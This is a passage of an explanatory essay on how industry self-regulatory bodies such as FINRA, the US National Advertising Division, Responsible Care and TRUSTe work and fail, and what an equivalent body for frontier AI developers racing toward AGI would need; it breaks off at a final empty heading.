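# Self-regulatory organisations and the race to build AGI: how they work and what would have to change

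## What is a self-regulatory organisation, and why do industries create them?

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a body that an industry runs or pays for to set rules for its members and check that they follow them. Stockbrokers, advertisers, doctors, toy makers and nuclear power companies have all created them. Many SROs have only the authority their members grant them, while some can fine a firm or bar it from the trade under a government agency's supervision. *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (Worley, 2018) proposed an SRO to keep developers from racing one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea with plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier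 AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before government stepped in, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李).

### Three kinds of body

Brokers in New York were regulating themselves long before the practice was called self-regulation. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* begins its history of securities SROs in 1792, and dates the sense of self-regulation as "control or supervision from within" to the early twentieth century. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 consumer-protection schemes, defines the term more broadly to include groups of firms, whole sectors and professions that agree to follow rules they make for their own conduct. They may write, monitor and enforce those rules alone, or share the work with government.

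A voluntary SRO has no legal power over firms, which may join or leave at will. Worley describes this as the usual form. These bodies keep their members by offering them benefits and shunning firms that stay outside. For example, developers seek the US Green Building Council's LEED certificate because it lets them show the public that a building meets an environmental standard.

A supervised SRO has compulsory membership and legally binding rules, and a government agency approves the rules and can overrule the SRO. This form is most common in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, is the model for the AI companies' 2026 plan, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In other securities markets, the stock exchange itself or a dealers' association may act as the SRO, as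 Carson describes in a World Bank paper.

Professional licensing bodies govern individuals by controlling who may practise as a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer, and their heaviest penalty ends a career. Worley counts the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association as de facto official regulators of this sort, which is a little loose, since in the United States a state board or court issues the licence. Professions can also lose the right to regulate themselves. In the Communications Consumer Panel's *Ensuring business protects the consumer*, Steve Brooker of Consumer Focus, a British consumer watchdog, pointed to the end of self-regulation for solicitors and medical staff in the UK. He thought self-regulation was declining generally.

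In practice, self-regulation and government involvement overlap. Governments had a formal role in developing fewer than half of the schemes in the OECD study, but officials advised and monitored a number of the others behind the scenes, most clearly in advertising.

### What an SRO does

An SRO's first function is to decide who may join and on what terms, and it can also expel members. How much this matters to a firm depends on what it loses by being outside. The OECD found that in financial services, governments can make membership a condition of an operating licence and can revoke the licence of a firm that breaks the scheme's rules. Expulsion may therefore close a business. Where customers don't know or care which firms are members, expulsion does a firm almost no harm.

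Members then need rules. In British advertising, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which the industry created in 1961, writes the code, and a sister body, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), decides whether an advertisement has broken it. People who work in a trade know its abuses, but they also have reason to keep the rules mild. The OECD warns that a scheme may have to weaken its commitments to win enough support.

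Inspection can mean waiting for complaints or looking for breaches, and the British bodies do both. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* records that they resolved more than 40,000 complaints concerning 25,397 advertisements, and that their monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million online ads. According to the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context*, only 383 cases went to formal investigation, and the ASA upheld 279 of them. Yet advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 ads that year as a result of the two bodies' work, so most of the effect evidently came through quicker and less formal routes.

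A voluntary body disciplines offenders largely through the businesses and customers they depend on. In the UK, the Committee of Advertising Practice can advise newspapers and other media owners to deny an offender advertising space, and can ask its members to withdraw trading privileges, such as the Royal Mail's discount on bulk post. The Advertising Standards Authority also lists social media influencers who routinely hide that they are advertising, and buys advertisements on the platforms to warn their followers.

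SROs use certification to inform outsiders, usually buyers, of something they could not easily check for themselves. The certification may be a mark, a rating or a seal, such as the Safety Toy mark in Japan or the age ratings that the Entertainment Software Rating Board gives to video games in the United States. An SRO can also withdraw certification as a penalty.

Sharing information is the least visible function of a self-regulatory organisation. The OECD notes that well-established schemes give members training and a place to exchange what they have learnt. In a dangerous industry this may matter more than all the other functions, because one firm's near-accident is a warning to every other firm with the same equipment.

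### One complaint, from filing to sanction

The National Advertising Division (NAD), run by the non-profit BBB National Programs, hears disputes about the truth of national advertising in the United States, but it has no power to compel anyone. In December 2023 the appliance maker Dyson used the division's fast track for single-issue cases to challenge Shuye Technology, a competitor that sells hair dryers under the name Laifen. Shuye had been advertising four of its models as the "fastest". It told the division that it would permanently drop the claim, so the division closed the case in January 2024 without judging whether the claim was true (BBB National Programs, 2024). For compliance purposes, the division treated Shuye's promise as though the division had recommended the change itself.

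In October 2024 Dyson complained again about substantially similar claims, and the division opened a compliance inquiry. That December it referred Laifen to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal advertising law, saying that Laifen had failed to address its concerns (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Refers Shuye Technology “Fastest” Hair Dryer Claims*, 2024). After consulting the division, Laifen withdrew all the challenged claims, and the division closed the inquiry. Dyson then found many more advertisements. The division contacted Laifen repeatedly and separately tried to get the platforms carrying the ads to remove them, but neither approach worked. In February 2026, more than two years after the first filing and with the ads still online, the division took the last step open to it and referred Laifen to the FTC and state attorneys general (BBB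 National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer Laifen to Federal and State Regulatory Authorities*, 2026).

Laifen never contested the original complaint. An advertiser that contests a complaint gets a decision on the merits, and must then state whether it will comply or appeal to a second panel, the National Advertising Review Board. Failing to respond is enough to trigger a referral to regulators, as happened to a supplement seller in NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (2026). Refusing to comply after an appeal is also enough, as happened with an animal health company in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Ticked Off* (2026).

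Referral brings in a backstop, the regulators' term for a government power that applies if the SRO fails. The government may still choose not to act. According to Citeline's *Salonpas Ad Claims Pass FTC Test After Firm Refuses NAD Review*, the drug maker Hisamitsu declined to give the division information about its Salonpas pain patches after a challenge from Pfizer, so the division sent the matter to the FTC, which chose not to enforce. Britain has a similar arrangement. Under ASA's *Compliance Procedures* (2025), advertisers that lose a case must give a written assurance that they will amend or withdraw the ad, and CAP's compliance team deals with any that refuse. If that fails too, the ASA can refer the case to Trading Standards, the public enforcement service, which decides for itself whether to act, according to ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*.

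Most American advertisers give way long before this point. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a table of outcomes for 143 cases, 12 of which ended in referral to government. The same table shows that competitors brought most of the cases (106), while the division's own monitoring produced 34, public-interest groups brought 3 and consumers brought none. Dyson had a commercial reason to keep watching Laifen, and it could see everything it needed on a public website.

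### Why firms set them up

Firms in the same trade share a reputation. Buyers who cannot tell an honest seller from a dishonest one will trust both less, so the honest seller has a reason to pay for something that restrains the other. Most of the schemes in the OECD study claimed to have built consumer confidence, but this is limited evidence because governments, businesses and civil society supplied the material, nobody had independently evaluated most of it, and the study left out areas where self-regulation had failed. The study is a good guide to what firms hope to gain from an SRO, but not to how often they gain it.

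A second motive is to forestall legislation. Worley cites the European advertising industry, whose members accepted voluntary standards to avoid government rules that might be less favourable and might differ from country to country. The OECD found the same aim in several of its cases, along with the argument that an industry can adapt its own code more easily when conditions change. The effort behind such a code probably rises and falls with the threat of legislation, which is a reason to scrutinise any SRO founded during a scandal.

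Self-regulation also saves governments money. The people who understand a new product mostly work for the companies that make it, and a government that lets them do the monitoring doesn't have to hire its own experts. Mark Meador, a commissioner of the FTC, said in 2025 that "industry self-regulation is better for everyone than government regulation", and the NAD reprinted the remark in its annual report. Companies like Dyson also get a quick way to challenge a rival without going to court.

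The remaining motive, which founders do not advertise, is to keep out competitors. A body that decides who meets the standard can set it too high for newcomers, or accredit its friends and make everyone else wait. The OECD lists barriers to entry among the dangers of self-regulation, along with favouritism where a few firms dominate a scheme's governance. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American AI developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Motives are usually mixed, and a rule that protects the public may also shut out a competitor, so the practical test is whether an outsider who meets the standard can join.

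### Free riders and capture

A free rider is a firm that benefits from an industry's reputation or safety without doing its share to maintain it. It may stay outside the SRO, where it avoids the burden of the rules and still benefits if a legislature leaves the industry alone because the SRO exists. Or it may join and quietly ignore the rules. Laifen behaved like the second kind. Its claim to be fastest had value only because shoppers still partly believe advertisements, which they do because most advertisers back down when challenged.

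The success of self-regulation depends a good deal on how many firms an industry has. Brooker thought it had failed in the British second-hand car market because there were too many dealers to control and enforcement was poor, but he believed it could work in an industry with fairly few firms. The OECD agrees that fewer firms make a scheme easier to manage. Each firm is easier to monitor and loses more if the whole industry gets a bad reputation. But a small group of firms can also collude more easily, and a scheme with five members is badly damaged when one leaves.

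Capture is control of a regulator by the firms it is meant to restrain. Scholars first worried about it in government agencies, whose staff hear from industry every day but seldom from the public. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* compares that long-standing concern with the position of SROs. An agency comes under industry control gradually, if at all, but an SRO is under it from the start because its members pay for it, staff it and often vote on its rules. Any independence it has must come from other sources, such as directors from outside the industry, published decisions or a supervising agency. Consumer groups might also help, but they played only a minor role in the OECD's 23 schemes.

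### Why an AGI race is a hard case

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The group changes, but *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observed that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at once. It listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the frontier models at the time. The same three companies are behind the 2026 plan. By Brooker's rule of thumb, this is a promising industry for self-regulation.

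Schuett and colleagues define AGI as a system that reaches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, while Worley requires it to be at least as good as humans at all tasks, so that it could replace a person in any job. Several frontier developers say their goal is to build AGI. An AGI race is a contest in which developers cut safety work, or move faster than they think wise, because they fear a rival will get there first. The fear makes sense if the winner takes most of the market, and Schuett and colleagues give this as one reason governments should not leave safety to the industry. They add that a failure would mostly harm outsiders, and that the harm might exceed anything a developer could pay in compensation.

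Existing SROs mostly ask their members to maintain a common standard. If every maker of hair dryers stops calling its product the fastest without proof, they all gain a little credibility and none loses ground to the others. A rule against racing would instead restrain the thing the members are competing over, and the burden would fall unevenly, because the leader would give up part of its lead while those behind gained time to catch up. A developer that kept the rule while a rival secretly broke it might fall behind for good, and fining the rival afterwards would not restore the developer's position. Expulsion, the usual last resort of a voluntary body, would also do little, because an expelled developer could carry on at full speed.

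## How does a self-regulator with legal powers work?

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public to belong to FINRA. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit company, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts its membership at about 3,200 firms, with 630,000 registered individuals.

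### Who pays and who votes

The industry pays for FINRA, with no taxpayer money. FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's trading volume, income, staff and branches. Another 23% came from charges for services such as qualification exams, and the remaining 17% from contract work, much of it for other regulators. The board returned $150 million to members that year because trading was so heavy.

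FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines for the year. FINRA accounts for fines separately and may spend them only on listed purposes such as investor education. FINRA (2026) assumed no fine money in its 2026 budget. It therefore has little financial reason to punish too much. It may still be tempted to please the firms that pay its fees, which in 2025 were the smallest share of members' revenue in 15 years.

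The board of FINRA has 23 seats: 12 for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive. FINRA's by-laws (*Composition and Qualifications of the Board*) require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect only seven of the 23, in separate contests for small, mid-size and large firms, so large firms cannot win all seven. The board appoints the other governors from candidates put forward by its nominating committee.

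Public governors cannot have any material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, but many have worked in the industry or regulated it. The current group includes a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and former SEC officials. They can follow a technical argument about trading rules, but they may also share the industry's assumptions.

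### Two tracks for changing a rule

FINRA's staff draft a rule, consult committees of members and take the draft to the board. FINRA says the board may publish the draft for comment, usually for one or two months. The proposal then goes to the SEC, where it follows one of two tracks.

Most new obligations need the SEC's prior approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC has 45 days from publication of a proposed rule to approve it, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it. It can extend this by another 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it has 180 days from publication to decide, which it can extend to 240. If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. The SEC must approve any rule that is consistent with securities law, so it cannot properly reject one just because it would have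 preferred another.

A recent change to the day-trading rules took effect a little over five months after FINRA filed it. Under the old rule, customers who made four or more day trades in five business days had to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. FINRA asked to replace this with a requirement that tracks the customer's actual exposure during the day. It filed the proposal on 29 December 2025, and the SEC published it on 14 January and took comments until 4 February, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). FINRA answered the comments in March and amended the timetable in April. The SEC approved the change on 14 April, its extended deadline. The new rule took effect on 4 June, though FINRA (2026) gave firms that needed longer until October 2027.

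Most commenters supported that change. Other changes take longer. FINRA also proposed cutting the time allowed for reporting certain bond trades from 15 minutes to one. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* records that in February 2024 the SEC first extended its deadline for deciding on the proposal, and the SEC extended it again that July.

On the second track, a rule takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it. FINRA can use this track to interpret an existing rule, change a fee or alter its own administration, and the SEC may extend it to other matters. In June 2025, for example, FINRA used it for a change that gives people time to ask the SEC for a stay before a sanction takes effect, and chose to make the change operative 30 days after filing (FINRA, 2025). In an emergency, the SEC can also let a rule take effect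 at once, before FINRA formally files it. FINRA can therefore act within days on some matters, but a substantial new duty for its members normally takes months.

### From examination to court

Most cases start with an inspection or a complaint. In 2025 FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations of firms it selected by risk, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause. Its computers also process an average of 884.9 billion market events a day, which staff use to look for manipulation. When examiners find a minor problem, they may warn the firm or ask it to correct the problem. They send serious matters to enforcement staff, who tell the firm or broker what charges they are considering and invite a reply.

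Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. The accused signs a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, which sets out the findings and the penalty. In signing, the accused gives up the right to a hearing, usually without admitting or denying the findings. If the two sides cannot agree, FINRA files a complaint. A panel, normally made up of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry, then hears the evidence. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's own appeal body.

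FINRA must then notify the SEC of every final sanction, and anyone affected has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC can also start one itself. It may uphold the penalty, or reduce or cancel one that it finds excessive. Someone who loses there can go to a federal court of appeals. Applying to the SEC does not ordinarily suspend a penalty, but in June 2025 FINRA filed a change that puts certain expulsions on hold, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2025). This protects a firm from being ruined by a mistake, but it can also make FINRA's heaviest penalty take effect much later.

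Over the year FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. It suspended four firms, expelled one, and ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions, down from 552 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Fewer actions could mean better conduct or weaker enforcement. The year's fines were small for the industry, at about one cent for every $100 of members' combined revenue, which was $776.8 billion according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

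If FINRA fails to enforce its rules and has no reasonable excuse, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, remove its officers, or suspend or revoke its registration.

### Why an SRO left alone investigates too little

There is a case for a supervising agency even if nobody at the SRO is corrupt. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modelled an SRO whose only aim is for its members to prosper. They found that it investigates fraud less often than customers would choose, because lax enforcement lets its members charge more. The numbers below come from Van Koten and Ortmann's later version of the model, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2014).

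A client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment that returns 200 one time in four and 20 the rest of the time. Only the agent sees the result, so an agent who receives 200 can report 20 and keep the other 180. One way to prevent this is for the SRO to investigate a proportion, *p*, of the low reports and take everything from any agent who has lied. The other is to pay agents a success fee whenever they report a high return. The less likely an investigation is, the larger the fee must be. Given how much the agents in this example dislike risk, the smallest fee that keeps them honest is (1 − *p*)² × 180. That is 180 with no investigations, about 83 if the SRO investigates 32% of low reports, and about 20 if it investigates 67%.

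Competition between the agents would otherwise push the fee down, but the SRO keeps it up by choosing a low *p*. It doesn't set *p* to zero because clients can put their money elsewhere. With no investigations, only about 15% of clients would hire an agent, compared with 37% at the middle rate and half at the highest. Members gain the most at the middle of the three rates.

The next version of the model includes a government that cares about clients. The government sees how much the SRO investigates and can then add its own investigations, which cost 40 each, compared with 10 for the SRO's. Clients pay for both. The table shows the results, with payoffs in the model's own units.

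| SRO investigates | Members' payoff with no government | Government's best response | Members' payoff after the response | Clients' payoff after the response |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate another 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | Do nothing | 11 | 13 |

If the government can't step in, the SRO chooses an investigation rate of 32% and its members get 17. If it can, the same rate would bring in government investigators and leave members with 10. The SRO does slightly better by raising its rate to 67%, which keeps the government out. The threat of government investigation therefore roughly doubles the SRO's rate, even though the government investigates nobody. Clients also do much better than if the government did all the investigating, because the SRO investigates more cheaply.

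Van Koten and Ortmann tested this in a Prague laboratory, where 168 people played the SRO or the government over ten rounds. At first, fewer than half of the pairs made the choices that the theory predicts. By the last few rounds 50–60% did, compared with 11% expected from random choices. Those playing the government learned quickly, but those playing the SRO often failed to think one move ahead. The experiment shows that people can learn to respond to such a threat when they can see the payoffs, but a real SRO has to guess what the government will do.

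The threat also depends on the government knowing how much the SRO actually investigates. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018), an SRO that can announce a strict policy and then carry out a lax one leaves all the investigating to the government, and the good result disappears. Van Koten's remedy is fairly light, requiring only that someone check that the SRO does what it announced and punish it if it does not. The SEC's power to examine and discipline FINRA is a check of this kind.

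Customers can also punish a cheat by taking their business elsewhere. A follow-up paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), found that an SRO's investigations can replace this penalty and leave customers worse off.

### The Nasdaq price scandal

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market profited from weak enforcement. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, owned Nasdaq and regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference, known as the spread. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so competition should often have pushed the spread down to 12.5 cents.

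In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used the odd eighths (one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths and seven-eighths), which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Comparable stocks on the New York and American exchanges did not show this pattern, and trading activity and the other usual explanations for wide spreads could not account for it. The two economists asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

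Newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994. Within days, dealers in several leading stocks, including Microsoft and Intel, began using odd eighths. A second paper, by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris, found that the average spread in some of these stocks fell by nearly half. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many dealers to change a habit together just after reading about it. Quotes alone could not prove an agreement, but government investigators later obtained more evidence, including recordings of traders' telephone calls.

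In 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers, and the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its market. The SEC found that dealers had too much influence over the NASD's regulatory work, and required it to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement and to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. The NASD had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman. The public majority on FINRA's board comes from these reforms.

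The SRO had the trading data throughout, but it was two academics who exposed the pattern, and the supervising agency had the power to act on it. Investors paid inflated spreads for years before the reforms came.

### Madoff and the limits of a second check

Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was an NASD member, had chaired Nasdaq and served on the NASD's board. He also ran a fraud in which he paid clients' withdrawals with other clients' deposits. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

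The NASD and later FINRA regularly examined Madoff's brokerage. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that examiners had come across several facts that, in hindsight, they should have pursued. Part of the problem was jurisdiction, since FINRA supervised Madoff as a broker, but the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which was the SEC's responsibility.

The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found in 2009 that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations without uncovering the fraud. Staff never checked with an independent third party that he had made the trades he claimed, although doing so would have exposed him. The DeMarzo model assumes that an investigation finds the truth, but Madoff's examiners at both levels relied heavily on information he gave them. Having two regulators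 therefore provided much less protection than it appeared to.

### How much misconduct remains

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, is a better guide to ordinary performance than scandals are. They used records from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, for about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted advisers as having a misconduct record if their records showed, for example, a regulatory penalty or a customer complaint that ended in a settlement or award.

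About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share exceeded 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, often at firms where misconduct was already more common.

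The study shows that compulsory membership and a public disciplinary record failed to keep many repeat offenders out of the industry, even though FINRA had the information needed to identify them. It can't show how advisers would have behaved without FINRA. A settled complaint also doesn't prove guilt, since a firm may pay to avoid the expense of a fight, while victims may never report other cases. Under a rule that took effect in 2022, FINRA can now require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside or accept restrictions on their business.

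### Ordering a standard for the power grid

A supervising agency may also face an SRO that has not written a rule at all. Congress addressed this problem for the electricity industry in a 2005 law, passed after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The law made reliability standards compulsory for companies that run the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an SRO, writes the standards and enforces them with fines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves each standard or sends it back. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to propose one on a specific matter.

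FERC used this power after gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation in California in April 2013 and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014 it gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting critical sites from physical attack. NERC filed one after 77 days, and FERC approved it that November. NERC was quick once it had an order and a deadline, but the order came nearly a year after the attack.

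Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately to an order. The SEC has more power because it can add to, delete or replace FINRA's rules itself after publishing its reasons and hearing objections, though it rarely does. Thomas would let the supervisor of an AI SRO order it to propose a rule by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one.

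## What happens when a self-regulator cannot punish its members?

A voluntary body has none of FINRA's legal powers, so it relies on persuasion and on whatever a firm would lose by leaving. Researchers have studied two such bodies unusually closely: Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, and TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites. Neither did what its seal or slogan promised, although Responsible Care may have prevented many accidents.

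### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

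Canadian chemical producers devised Responsible Care, and the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. According to the association's *Responsible Care*, members voted that October to make participation a condition of membership. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had about 180 member firms, which made most of the industry's output.

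The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices for firms to follow but set no results for them to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

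Scholars did not all expect this to fail. Some thought the association's thousands of meetings a year would substitute for penalties. Executives of lagging firms would be embarrassed in front of their peers, better firms would share what they knew, and attitudes would gradually change. Others expected firms to join for the reputation without making the effort to improve.

### Did members pollute less?

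Since 1987, US law has required manufacturing plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted the emissions by how toxic each chemical was, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and what it reported.

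Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by about 11% of a standard deviation a year, a small gap but unlikely to be chance. King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2, after adjusting for size and other differences. The gap in scores was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

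Firms chose whether to join, which complicates any comparison between members and non-members. If the firms with the most stubborn pollution were the keenest to join, members would have improved slowly even without the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for influences that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant they were studying. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow now has more reason to join, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nobody has pressed that plant to change.

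Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered fewer plants, mostly found no difference, and an increase of 7–9% in some calculations. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

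King and Lenox suggest that a firm might pollute more after joining because membership works as a kind of insurance. After an accident or in a lawsuit, the company can point to the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice. If campaigners and neighbours also leave it alone, it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

### Accidents were different

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a large benefit when they looked at accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. They calculated that even this smaller reduction was worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

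The contrast probably arises because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A firm that learns how to prevent explosions will therefore usually do so without being forced. If this is right, a voluntary body can spread knowledge that its members want to use, but it struggles to make them sacrifice their own interests for the benefit of outsiders, as a developer would by slowing down in an AGI race.

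### Adding outside certification

By 2002 the law had come to require most of what was in Responsible Care. Debra Phillips, who ran the programme, wrote in the magazine *Quality Digest* that 87% of its content had gone beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% still did. Outsiders were also calling for independent oversight. That year the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by outside auditors. Some members objected that they did not need another audit and that nobody had shown that such systems improved performance.

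The objectors seem to have had a point. Two later studies compared the change in members' emissions or accidents after certification became mandatory in 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed the emissions of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement.

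The auditors' instructions may explain the result. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, auditors review a company's goals, procedures and records, observe the workplace and interview employees to check whether the company follows the programme's requirements and its own rules. A plant can therefore pass this kind of audit without reducing its emissions.

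The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) says that members' injury rate has fallen by more than 26% since 2017 and that members are three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. But it does not adjust for firm size or type of work. King and Lenox's results show how misleading unadjusted figures can be. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in the period they studied, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions while improving more slowly than non-members.

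### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit organisation that certified websites' privacy practices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was one of its founders. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for its seal, and eBay displayed it on the page where new customers registered. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) notes that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. It later added substantive rules, though several repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. It relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and users' complaints.

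TRUSTe earned a fee from a site only if it certified it. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change its practices. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. In reply to an early version of his study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to change something before they got the seal. It also said that it had publicly terminated Gratis Internet's membership before New York's attorney general sued the company. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and the attorney general's case later showed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

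To test whether the seal meant anything, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose computers visited websites to see how they behaved. The computers gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman then compared about 529,000 popular sites.

SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. One seal holder, MaxMoolah, promised "free" gifts to people who signed up for its partners' offers. A test address given to the site received 485 emails a week.

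TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly condemned sites. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepted that a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. His test therefore measures whether users could trust a certified site, which is what most of them probably thought the seal meant, rather than whether the site kept its agreement with TRUSTe. In a comment on its blog, TRUSTe acknowledged that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out. As with the Nasdaq dealers, an academic found problems that the SRO had missed.

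### Who wants a cheap badge?

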